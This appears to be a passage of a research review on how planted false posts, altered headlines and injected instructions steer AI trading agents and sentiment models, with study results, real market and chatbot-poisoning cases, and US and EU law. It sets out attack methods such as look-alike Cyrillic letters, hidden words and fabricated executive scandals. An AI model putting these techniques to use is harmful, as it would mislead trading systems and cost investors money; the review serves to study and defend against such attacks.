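A trading system turns a forecast into an order, so a false post may change the forecast without changing the order. It may also change the order and happen to make the investor money. Researchers therefore measure both how often the decision changes and how much the account gains or loses, and the two measures often lead to different conclusions.

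### Early attacks on stock predictors

The first experiments of this kind came before trading agents. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three small neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Their data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. A Twitter user can't edit other people's tweets, so the researchers added a new tweet that copied a genuine one but replaced one word with a near-synonym.

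The extra tweet changed 12–20% of predictions, depending on the network and on how the researchers chose the word. A random choice changed 5–12%. Both figures count only predictions that were correct before the attack. Except in the random trials, the researchers chose the word using calculations on the network's internal numbers, so a real attacker would need a copy of the network. In a trading simulation that started with $10,000, the attack cost the investor an extra $3,200 over about two years.

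The added tweets worked because these networks reacted to small differences in wording that a person would ignore. The tweets made no false claims about a company.

### One altered headline in 14 months

Language models have since become the usual way to score financial news. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that combines a price forecast with a language model's sentiment scores for headlines. It traded ten large American stocks in a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. Without an attack it returned 19.2%, while a version that used only prices returned 7.9%.

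The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day. In one attack, they replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so that the model would fail to match the headline to the stock. In the other, they added negative words that a web browser hides from people but a program still reads. They ran the simulation about 8,000 times, varying the stock and the day.

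With FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, the look-alike letters stopped 99% of headlines from being matched to the right stock, and the hidden words reversed the sentiment of 66%. The look-alike letters lowered the average return by 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words lowered it by 3.2. The largest drop in any single case was 17.7 points over the full 14 months, though the abstract describes it as annual.

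That worst case came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, and both attacks produced the same loss. They probably changed an order in the same way, which then affected how the system invested its cash for the next year. Using look-alike letters in headlines about Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.6 points. Part of the effect may therefore come from the simulation's sensitivity to any early change. Removing one random headline on the same days would help show how large that part is.

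The abstract lists nine language models, but the results cover ten. The table compares four of them under the look-alike-letter attack. The average change counts both gains and losses as disruption, so it does not measure the average loss.

| Model | Return without attack | Average change, points | Worst case, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 | −16.0 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 | −17.7 |
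| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | −7.0 |

The models trained for finance earned more without an attack but were easier to disrupt. OpenAI's o3 often recognised the foreign letters. Rizvani and colleagues also report the share of days on which the attack affected each model. For nine of the ten models, this figure equals the drop in correctly matched headlines to one decimal place, so the two are probably not separate measurements.

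A forum user could not carry out either attack on a news agency's headline. Using look-alike letters in their own post would only make the system less likely to connect the post with the company. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the losses a wrong sentiment score can cause than of a Reddit user's ability to cause them.

The researchers invited 83 people who work in financial technology to answer a questionnaire about whether the design was realistic, and 27 did. Twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. Nine said their organisations used language models to score news sentiment, or planned to. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic. These are opinions about what could happen, from a small group that the researchers contacted themselves.

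### Fabricated news against a trading agent

Wang and Saxena tested an attack in which a forum user posts a false claim in plain words. Their agent is a 130-line program that calls GPT-4o-mini once for each decision. It gives the model recent prices, technical indicators, the account's current position and some news. The model returns buy, sell or hold and a number of shares.

The researchers added one fabricated item to the news and compared the agent's decision with the one it had made without that item. As a baseline, they also added instructions meant to override the agent's own. They used 25 fabricated items and 20 sets of instructions on 15 American stocks, and ran each combination ten times.

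| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| Injected instructions | 13.8% |

The figure for injected instructions includes some that told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Excluding those raises the figure to 16%. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose, since false news gives it a reason to trade, whereas an order to ignore its instructions conflicts with them.

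Two false reports, one that the chief executive had been arrested and one that the finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run. They still changed every decision when the researchers added as many as 240 other headlines, which they tried on three stocks. But those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false report.

The full study includes about 10,000 decisions, but the sample is less varied than that makes it sound. The main comparison uses a single trading day, and the ten runs of each combination are nearly identical, so it is closer to 375 separate tests of fabricated news under the same market conditions.

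Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since 150 repeat runs without added text produced none. But those runs didn't test adding a harmless news item, and the researchers acknowledge that their rates measure the effect of the whole added block. In Zhang and Stadie's forecasting experiment, even a genuine article changed 22% of decisions on stocks.

#### Credibility cues

Success rates fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers removed a named source or an urgent tag, but they tested this on only one story about one stock, with five runs for each wording. Introducing a claim as unconfirmed cut success rates by 60–80%. The length of the item made little difference.

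Lu and Zhang, by contrast, found that the publisher's name made almost no difference to forecasts. The two results may be compatible, because a forecaster can lower its estimate slightly when a source looks weak, but a trading agent has to choose between buying, selling and holding. If a story is barely convincing enough to trigger a sale, a small loss of credibility can prevent the sale every time.

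Real breaking news often has these cues too, so an agent that ignored every urgent report from a named source would miss many of the events its owner wants it to act on.

#### What the agent was about to do

The same text can affect two agents very differently. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy, because genuine indicators already supported buying. A false event changed 69% of decisions to hold and all decisions to buy.

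None of the attacks changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock. It was going to sell whether the position had made or lost money, so bad news made no difference. Few investors would want an agent that always sells at the next opportunity, so this result is weak evidence about agents that hold shares for months.

In a test on five stocks, false events changed 70% of a trading agent's decisions under an aggressive setting and 28% under a conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but gave no protection on the two it had planned to buy.

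#### Changed decisions and steered trades

The 62% success rate includes any change to the action or the number of shares, so an attack that posts good news counts as a success even if the agent sells. Wang and Saxena accept this because an unexpected trade can still be worth something to someone who bets on it, but a promoter who owns a stock needs agents to buy it.

A separate experiment with 22 false events measured whether the agent's decisions changed in the direction the attacker intended. The agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs, and 474 of those changes (48% of all runs) matched the attacker's intention. In another 60 runs, the agent responded to bad news by cancelling a planned purchase but did not sell, which might still benefit a short seller. The other nine changes went against the attacker's intention.

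The direction of trade changes was much harder to control with vague text. When the item described a shift in market mood instead of an event, only 52% of changes went the intended way. The Larkmoor post would probably do better because it describes a specific event, although the researchers did not test a new contract among their 22 events.

#### Results by model

Although GPT-4o-mini is now dated, Wang and Saxena argue that retail traders would choose a similar model, because a fast model can trade before news goes stale and a cheap one can be used to track many stocks. But an investor who checks the market once a day has little need for speed.

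The researchers also tested 12 of their strongest false events on four models and three stocks. In one condition, a label marked the item as adversarial, as in the main experiment, and in the other, the item appeared unlabeled as the first headline in the feed.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
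| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appears immune in the first column because it discounts text already labeled as hostile. A real attacker would not add that label, so the second column is the more useful guide. The second column also suggests that the main results may be too low for agents that read false items as ordinary news.

GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, changed 45% of its decisions when the researchers used five strong attacks on five stocks, all labelled. GPT-4o changed 44% and GPT-4o-mini 65% in the same test. When GPT-5 had planned no trade, it never acted on the two reports about executives, though the smaller models often did. For the other three stocks, it acted on them in 33–100% of runs. GPT-5 did no better overall than GPT-4o, though newer and more capable models might.

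### Social posts and teams of agents

Other researchers have tested systems that read more text or divide the work among several agents, and they usually report lower rates. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents, running on versions of GPT-4.1, that traded Bitcoin and four technology stocks over 61 days in early 2026. Analyst agents read news, Reddit posts and market data, two researcher agents argued for and against buying, and a trader agent and a risk manager agent made the decision.

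The researchers replaced 10% of the news articles with false ones. They counted an attack as a success only if the team made the trade the attacker wanted on a day when it would otherwise have done something else. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the goal was a sale and 19% when it was a purchase.

Na and colleagues also added hidden instructions to 10% of the Reddit posts. This attack succeeded 30% of the time for sales and 24% for purchases. Wang and Saxena found instructions far weaker than false news, but in this study they did at least as well, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two studies also used different instructions, so neither result establishes which attack is generally stronger.

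In *AutoRedTrader*, one agent traded Bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023. The attack made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and used feedback from the agent to improve later attempts. It changed only 16 decisions, a success rate of 26.67%, even though the agent retrieved far more planted text than a forum user could normally supply.

That attack also altered the agent's own prompt to make it overconfident or fearful of losses, which no forum post could do directly. Without this step, the attack changed 14 of 60 decisions. The rate was probably low, despite so much planted text, because the changes were subtle. An altered percentage gives an agent less reason to trade than news of an executive's arrest.

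*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the forum case. The researchers planted social media posts about Apple in a system that traded Apple shares in November 2021. One GPT-4o-mini agent read the posts, two others covered news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their outputs. Planted posts made up 15–75% of those the first agent read, and the researchers measured the change in the month's return.

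| Share of posts that were planted | Change with negative posts, points | Change with random posts, points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| 30% | −3.2 | +0.9 |
| 45% | −3.6 | +2.3 |
| 60% | −4.3 | +1.6 |
| 75% | −4.4 | +1.7 |

Posts with random opinions did no harm, but consistently negative ones reduced the return. Most of the damage appeared once the negative posts reached 30% of what the agent read. Reaching that share would take an enormous campaign for Apple, but only three posts for Larkmoor, where the agent might find just ten in a week. A system with a single agent lost 5–6 points even at the lowest share, so the way a team of agents combines its evidence matters.

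Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and again found that the negative posts caused the damage. But both tests cover only one stock in one month. In a falling market, negative posts might instead keep a system out of a losing trade.

Two further studies are less relevant to forum posts. *TradeTrap* (2025) disrupts a trading agent's market information, strategy, account record and order execution, and measures how this changes the agent's decisions and final portfolio value. According to Na and colleagues, *TradeTrap*'s attacks assume access to the system's internal tools.

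*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, divides a team of trading agents into the same four roles that Na and colleagues used and attacks each role in tests on six technology stocks. It concludes that attacks on the agents' prompts can spread through the team to the final decision. An outsider could attempt some of these attacks by posting text, but others require changing an agent's instructions from inside the system.

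The differences between the main rates are therefore mostly differences in method:

| Study | Planted text | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One false item, usually about a dramatic event | Any change in the order | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | 10% of news articles | The attacker's chosen trade | 19–22% |
| *AutoRedTrader* | 69% of retrieved items, subtly altered | Any change in the decision | 27% |
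| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of social posts | Change in monthly return | −0.6 to −4.4 points |

As in the retrieval experiments, all four start with the planted text already in the system's data.

### From a changed decision to money

Suppose an agent manages $10,000 and can borrow another $10,000. Larkmoor shares trade at $20, and the agent would not normally trade them. After reading about the invented contract, it buys 800 shares for $16,000, about the size of the orders that Wang and Saxena's attacks produced.

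If *V* is the value of the order, *r* the price change before the agent sells, and *c* the cost of buying and selling as a share of *V*, the result is:

gain or loss = V × (r − c)

Wang and Saxena estimate that slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price the investor gets, would cost at most about $20 on an order of this size in a thinly traded stock. Buying and then selling would cost $40, so *c* is 0.25%.

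| Price change after the purchase | Result before costs | Trading cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | −$480 | $40 | −$520 |
| None | $0 | $40 | −$40 |
| +3% | +$480 | $40 | +$440 |

If a 3% rise and a 3% fall are equally likely, the average loss is $40. An unnecessary purchase at a fair price therefore costs little on average, although it exposes the investor to a risk they did not choose. The loss is much larger when other people have already believed the post and pushed the price up. The agent then buys at the inflated price, perhaps from the promoter, and loses money when the company denies the contract.

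If the agent reads the post only half the time and buys in half of those cases, the expected loss from a 3% fall is a quarter of $520, or $130.

Simulations that replay historical prices leave out the most damaging part of this process, because the false post can't move the price in them. This helps explain why changed decisions and losses match so poorly. When Na and colleagues took over the risk manager's input directly, they controlled 97% of the decisions that could change. The typical successful attack still left the final value of a $100,000 account unchanged, and the average loss was $43 per attempt. Many of the changed orders probably had no effect, because an account that holds no shares and can't sell short has nothing to sell.

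Wang and Saxena also found small effects from single attacks. Over two months and six stocks, one false item left the agent an average of $30 better off if the item was positive and $125 better off if it was negative. Good news planted every day left the agent an average of $1,309 ahead of an unattacked agent. Most of that gain came from the chipmaker Micron, and the average for the other five stocks was $590. Daily bad news cost an average of $309, mainly because the agent missed rising prices.

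The attack is harmful despite the gains. With false good news every day, the largest fall from the account's peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The investor took on more risk because of invented reports and was lucky that prices rose.

In the *AutoRedTrader* test, the main attack reduced the agent's return from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. The test covered 60 days of one volatile asset, so a few lucky trades could easily outweigh an attack's effect.

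### Would many agents trade together?

Wang and Saxena argue that the danger grows when thousands of agents read the same feeds through a few similar models. One false post could make many of them buy at once, and the rising price could then attract other traders who follow trends. The attacker would pay nothing extra for each additional agent.

The size of the combined order depends on four things:

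total order = N × P(exposed) × P(steered | exposed) × V

*N* is the number of agents watching the stock, and *V* is now the average size of their orders. Suppose 100 agents watch Larkmoor, half of them read the post, and 48% of those buy $16,000 of shares each. Together, those 24 agents buy $384,000 of shares. If $500,000 of Larkmoor shares trade on a normal day, these orders could raise the price sharply. The same orders would have no visible effect on Apple's price.

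The agents don't need to communicate for this to happen, because a large group with the same tendency to buy will produce a predictable amount of buying even if each agent decides independently. The result depends on whether they read the post at about the same time and whether the others do nothing or sell.

Some of Wang and Saxena's results suggest that agents would differ more than the paper's argument assumes. Agents that already owned the stock didn't change their decisions, and for some stocks the conservative setting blocked every attack. Two customers' agents could therefore respond differently even with the same model and feed. Customers who approve each trade themselves would also spread the orders out.

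The test of four models is the closest to direct evidence that different agents would react alike, but the researchers tested each model separately. The models changed their decisions in 46–72% of cases, so all four could have changed together in as many as 46% of cases or in none. Even when all four change their decisions, one might buy while another cancels a purchase.

The simulation also has only one account, and its orders don't affect the price. Wang and Saxena say they did not measure how many agents it would take to move a market, and they leave that to future simulations.

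There is little evidence from outside simulations. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account briefly lowered American share prices, but Wang and Saxena know of no estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Na and colleagues cite six-figure losses by AI agents that controlled real money. In some of those cases, an attacker's messages led an agent to transfer funds, which is theft from one account rather than a group of agents trading on false news.

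The design of existing agents gives some reason for concern. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena found none that both checked where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage. But academic systems may differ from those brokers' customers use.

Brokers could test the claim with their own records. They could find false posts that spread widely, then compare the orders that agents placed in the following minutes with those of human customers who held similar positions. If agents bought or sold together far more than people did, and the agents' logs showed that they had read the post, that would be good evidence of the effect Wang and Saxena predict.

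## Has this happened in real markets, and what does the law say?

False posts moved share prices long before people could let AI agents trade for them. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. KQED reports that the tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. Eastern time and that the main share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped from 14,697 to 14,554 and then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Reuters estimated that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. Anyone who sold near the bottom missed the recovery that reversed other shareholders' losses.

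It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs. The speed of the drop would be a clue, but reports of it differ. Newsday (2013) reports that the S&P 500 fell 14 points and recovered in about five seconds, which is too fast for people. KQED's "within minutes" would leave people time to read a tweet and sell.

The hoax also depended on AP's reputation. A new forum account making the same claim would have had far less effect. Before the attack, someone had tried to trick AP staff into giving up access to the company's network.

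### Paid articles about small companies

A closer match for the Larkmoor post is a group of articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where outside contributors write about stocks. In April 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 27 firms and individuals after finding that companies had paid writers to promote their shares on such sites. One of the companies, Galena Biopharma, was fined $200,000, and its former chief executive had to pay over $1.3 million, according to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*.

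In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) studied fraudulent articles identified by the SEC's undercover investigation, so they didn't have to guess from the wording which articles were fake. They found that these articles increased retail trading and raised prices.

According to Advisor Perspectives (2018), another study found, by contrast, that prices reacted to fake articles no differently from a matched control sample, so the market must have discounted the fakes. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the control articles were genuine, investors may have believed both kinds. The companies were also worth only $41.3 million on average, and shares in companies that small are so volatile that a modest effect is hard to detect.

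There is more agreement about which companies are exposed, and the fictional Larkmoor would be a typical target. In *Fake News in Financial Markets*, an early draft, Kogan and colleagues found a stronger price effect at volatile companies with little media coverage and many retail shareholders. *The ripple effect* found a stronger influence on stocks that few people trade. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research in which the writers of fake articles favoured companies with complex accounts and little guidance about future earnings, and published more in the days before quarterly results.

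The early draft also raises the possibility that the companies were involved. At small and mid-sized firms, insider trading and company press releases coincided with the fake articles and helped predict both the price reaction and its later reversal. Kogan and colleagues treat this as a hint of manipulation but not as proof. Company involvement would matter for AI tools because a company that plants fake articles can also publish an announcement that seems to confirm them.

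*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* found that fake articles on Seeking Alpha drew more attention than legitimate ones, that commenters showed no sign of recognising them, and that the site's editors did only modestly better. An AI tool would therefore probably find no warning in the comments under a fake article.

After the SEC announced the fraud, retail investors traded less on all news from these platforms, including news from honest writers, and trading volume for small firms fell by 23.5%. Kogan and colleagues attribute the decline to lost trust and try to rule out other explanations.

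The same kind of promotion apparently continues. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) charged RB Capital Partners, its owners and the former chief executive of Solar Integrated Roofing over an alleged scheme to promote the roofing company's stock. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses California fund of running $26 million pump-and-dump scheme* (2026) reports that the fund allegedly praised the stock on Twitter while selling more than a billion shares. The allegations describe promotion aimed at human readers.

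### Bots that attach small stocks to famous ones

In *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018), Cresci, Lillo and colleagues looked for coordinated promotion in about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017. Twitter users mark a stock with a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by its ticker symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple. The researchers found many tweets that listed popular, valuable companies next to obscure ones from unrelated industries, so anyone following the large company's cashtag would also see the small one.

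A bot-detection program classified 18,509 of the accounts behind the suspicious tweets (71%) as automated. Such programs make mistakes, but Twitter suspended 37% of those accounts within a few months. The promoted stocks mostly traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges. Retweets made up 76% of tweets about over-the-counter stocks, compared with 25% for NASDAQ stocks.

This is good evidence that someone tried to promote these stocks, but not that their prices moved. A sentiment feed that counts every cashtag would record a surge of interest in a company that almost nobody was discussing.

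Cresci and colleagues also mention what would be the earliest known case of software acting on planted posts. In 2014 an unknown company called Cynk Technology was briefly worth $6 billion, supposedly because trading algorithms had detected a fake discussion on social media and bought the shares. They cite a Mashable article and did not examine the trades themselves, so the algorithms' role is unconfirmed.

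### Posts written for chatbots

Text planted specifically for AI tools to read is newer, and most of the known examples are covert marketing. In the spring of 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. These peptides are mostly injectable compounds, some of which companies market for muscle growth or anti-ageing. The moderators said sellers were spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

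The posts rarely looked like adverts. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs reports that one moderator described vague questions that attract a lot of argument, and brands then inserting their names into the discussion. Some of the accounts had long, ordinary-looking histories, and some belonged to real people whom companies had paid or rewarded. The moderator also worried about punishing innocent users. The moderators inferred all of this from the posts, and neither article measures whether any chatbot's answers changed.

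Shanzila Ahmed runs ReachLLM, a marketing start-up that creates Reddit posts and other content so that AI systems will mention its clients. She told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the start-up's posts within a day of their creation and that Reddit had since removed some of them, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

Ahmed sells this service, so she has an interest in making it sound effective. But if she is right, new posts can reach ChatGPT within a day, a step that the retrieval experiments assumed without testing it. That is also fast enough that a stock promoter could sell before a moderator deletes the post.

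Ahmed added that some customers in niche industries got citations by creating and moderating subreddits. This weakens a defence Reddit relies on, because its volunteer moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. The promoter of a small stock could likewise open a forum about it and decide which replies stay up.

This kind of success may not last. When ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell in August 2026, Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Burson advised clients through Axios not to depend on any single channel.

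### Falsehoods posted as protest

Other people post falsehoods because they object to AI companies using their writing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing effort to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. One subreddit devoted to this gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

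Its members wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave the same cause and date of death to people who asked. DuckDuckGo appears to have since corrected the answer.

This is the clearest public example of planted forum text changing an AI answer, because the claim was so odd that it is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. The group wanted to spoil training data, but the text probably reached this search summary through retrieval. The AP hoax, which also claimed harm to a president, made the market fall 1%, but AdNews reports no effect on prices in this case.

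### The Solana report

In November 2024 a user of X reported losing about $2,500 after he asked ChatGPT for help with a trading bot for Solana, a blockchain on which people trade crypto tokens. ChatGPT recommended a programming interface that thieves controlled, and he gave that interface the private key to his wallet.

Scam Sniffer, a crypto security firm, then pointed to GitHub repositories that promoted the same interface, and press reports called the case AI poisoning. The repositories support that theory but don't establish it. Programmers often copy code from GitHub, so the thieves may have been trying to deceive people rather than ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT learned of the interface from planted text, an investigator would need OpenAI's training data or a record of what the chatbot looked up. Even if the thieves did plant the text, the result was the theft of one wallet, with no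 effect on the price of a security.

### Reddit's response

Reddit reported on 6 July 2026 that it had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, using language models to detect "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour and artificial hype". It also checks for suspicious signs when someone creates an account. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit blocks 23 million spam views a day, revokes close to two million fake votes a day, and makes some suspicious accounts prove that a human runs them.

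Reddit says users saw 20% less spam. The Star and Social Media Today report this as a drop from a year earlier, while Engadget reports it as a drop from the previous three months. Social Media Today also takes the 23 million figure as a sign of increased activity, but Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools.

These numbers count only the spam Reddit recognises, so we can't tell from them how much it misses. A well-written post about a fake contract is the sort of thing it would miss. The numbers also don't separate posts about stocks from other posts.

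Reddit took no action against the poisoning subreddit. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group was clearly satire, so its posts would not generally count as misleading under the platform's rules. People would surely recognize the group's rabies story as a joke, but DuckDuckGo's summary repeated it as news. Reddit's policy doesn't cover that kind of error because it is based on whether a post misleads people.

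### Why a market case would be hard to prove

| Case | False or covert text posted deliberately? | AI or algorithm acted on it? | Price of a security moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP hoax, 2013 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Cynk, 2014 | Reported | Reported, not verified | Yes |
| Paid stock articles, exposed 2017 | Yes | Not studied | Yes in one study, no clear effect in another |
| Solana interface, 2024 | Suspected | Yes | No, one wallet emptied |
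| Peptide posts, 2026 | According to moderators | Not shown | No security involved |
| ReachLLM posts, 2026 | Yes | According to the marketer | No security involved |
| False report of Trump's death, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No effect reported |

None of these is a confirmed case of planted forum text moving a security's price through an AI tool, though one may have happened unnoticed.

Suppose Larkmoor's shares rise 8% on the day of the false post. To blame AI tools, an investigator would have to show that someone posted the claim to deceive, that a tool read it, that it changed the tool's output, and that the resulting orders raised the price. Reddit holds the account records, the AI company holds the search logs, brokers hold the orders, and the exchange sees only the trades. People can also read the post, so some of the buying would have happened without any AI. Even a client who traded on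 a sentiment feed would not know which post had changed the score.

Regulators also have little reason to check whether a post misled AI agents. If the person who wrote it bought shares beforehand and sold them as the price rose, the SEC can bring an ordinary fraud case without finding out whether the buyers were people or agents, and the enforcement release might never mention AI. When these records do mention AI, it may have played a different role. *SEC Charges Three "Fake" Crypto Trading Platforms with Scheme Targeting Retail Investors*, from Securities Docket, describes a case in which the defendants allegedly deceived human investors by promising profits from AI-generated tips.

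### American law on the person who posts

The main American rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In connection with the purchase or sale of a security, it forbids schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any person". The SEC has to prove that the defendant meant to deceive or was at least reckless, but not that anyone relied on the false statement. The rule clearly covers a Larkmoor shareholder who invents a contract in order to sell at a higher price.

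The answer should be the same if only trading agents read the post. An agent is not a legal person, but its owner is, and the owner's money paid for the shares. A court would probably treat the false claim as having reached the owner through the agent.

Text that only a machine would believe is a harder case. A false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. No reasonable investor would sell shares because of a joke about a chief executive and rabies, but an AI agent might. The person who posted the joke could argue that it was immaterial, and the SEC could reply that reasonable investors now use AI agents. A protester who never thought about share prices would also have a good defence on intent.

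Investors who sue on their own behalf have to show that they relied on the false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance when the shares trade in an efficient market, because investors there rely on a price that reflects public statements. An investor would then not have to prove what an agent read. But the presumption is hard to use for thinly traded stocks, which are the most exposed to planted text.

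Section 9(a)(2) of the 1934 Act also forbids trading that creates a misleading appearance of activity, or that moves a price to get others to buy or sell. It would apply to a promoter who posted about a stock and also traded it to make its rise look real. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who describes a security in return for payment from a company, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment. This applies even if the description is true, so it would cover flattering posts that a listed company paid for in the hope that a chatbot would repeat them.

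The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, covers crypto assets that are commodities and not securities, and its wording is close to that of Rule 10b-5. Covert praise for a credit card or a broker falls under consumer law. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones.

### Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation

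European Union law depends less on whether anyone was deceived. Under Article 12(1)(c) of the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation covers spreading information, including rumours, on the internet or elsewhere, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. The person spreading it must have known, or "ought to have known", that the information was false or misleading.

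Unlike the American rule, this one can cover carelessness, so a user who repeats the Larkmoor rumour without checking it is at more risk than in the United States. It also differs in referring to signals without specifying who or what must receive them, so a false post that is likely to mislead trading programs fits the wording fairly well even if no person reads it. The price need not move, and Article 15 of the same regulation also forbids attempts.

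Under Article 12(2)(d), someone who takes a position in a stock, gives an opinion on it in the media and then profits from the effect on its price commits manipulation unless they properly disclose their interest when they give the opinion. That could apply to ordinary hype as well as to lies.

An AI vendor might come under the regulation too. A chatbot that tells thousands of customers about the Larkmoor contract is spreading the rumour, and a regulator could argue that a vendor with weak checks ought to have known it was false. This interpretation of the text is not an established rule. The regulation covers instruments that trade on European venues, and a separate EU law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, has a similar ban for crypto-assets.

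### The investor whose agent believed the post

A ban on false posts doesn't reverse the trades they cause. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the terms. An investor who authorised an AI agent to trade would therefore usually have to keep the shares it bought and seek compensation from whoever posted the falsehood, who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

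A claim against the broker depends on whether the broker recommended the trade or only carried it out. Under SEC rules, a broker that recommends a stock to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest. If the broker's own agent repeats a forum rumour as a recommendation, the broker may therefore have to explain why it relied on the rumour. If the customer connected an outside assistant, the broker can answer that it only carried out an order. Robinhood could use its disclaimer about third-party agents to make that argument.

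### Duties on firms that run the tools

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures "where appropriate" against attempts to manipulate training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. The provision on training data covers corpus poisoning. Retrieval poisoning would have to fall under the provision on inputs, and it is debatable whether a plain false statement is such an input, since a model that repeats it has processed it correctly.

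Most of these tools fall outside this duty. The Act's high-risk list includes two main financial uses: judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It does not include trading agents, stock assistants or sentiment feeds. A poisoned credit-scoring model would be covered, but forum posts about listed companies are an unlikely way to poison one.

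Trading rules apply more directly, but they target problems with the order itself. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits or have the wrong price or size. EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. A $16,000 order for Larkmoor shares at the market price would pass such checks, because only the reason for placing it is wrong.

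General duties of supervision fill some of the gap. In June 2024 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers under the SEC, reminded its members that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It said supervision should cover data integrity and the reliability and accuracy of models. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Its statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without approval. A firm that let an agent trade on unchecked forum posts could break these duties, but neither document specifies how firms should check posts.

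New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, published guidance on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. It added no new requirements but explained how existing ones apply. Most of it concerns deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, stolen personal data and weak suppliers. The advice on suppliers is the most useful for poisoning, since a bank that buys a sentiment feed could ask the vendor how it screens for coordinated posting.

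Regulators have mostly offered retail investors warnings. In a joint alert in January 2024, the SEC, FINRA and the association of state regulators cautioned that AI-generated information may be based on inaccurate, incomplete or misleading data, and advised investors not to rely on it alone. Investors can't follow that advice if an AI agent buys stocks without asking them first.

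## Can filters find poisoned text?

Firms that must supervise what their AI tools read will often start with a filter, a program that automatically removes suspicious text. Several filters could check the Larkmoor post before it reaches an investor. Corpus developers filter web pages, forums filter accounts and posts, and the operator of a search tool can filter passages just before the model reads them.

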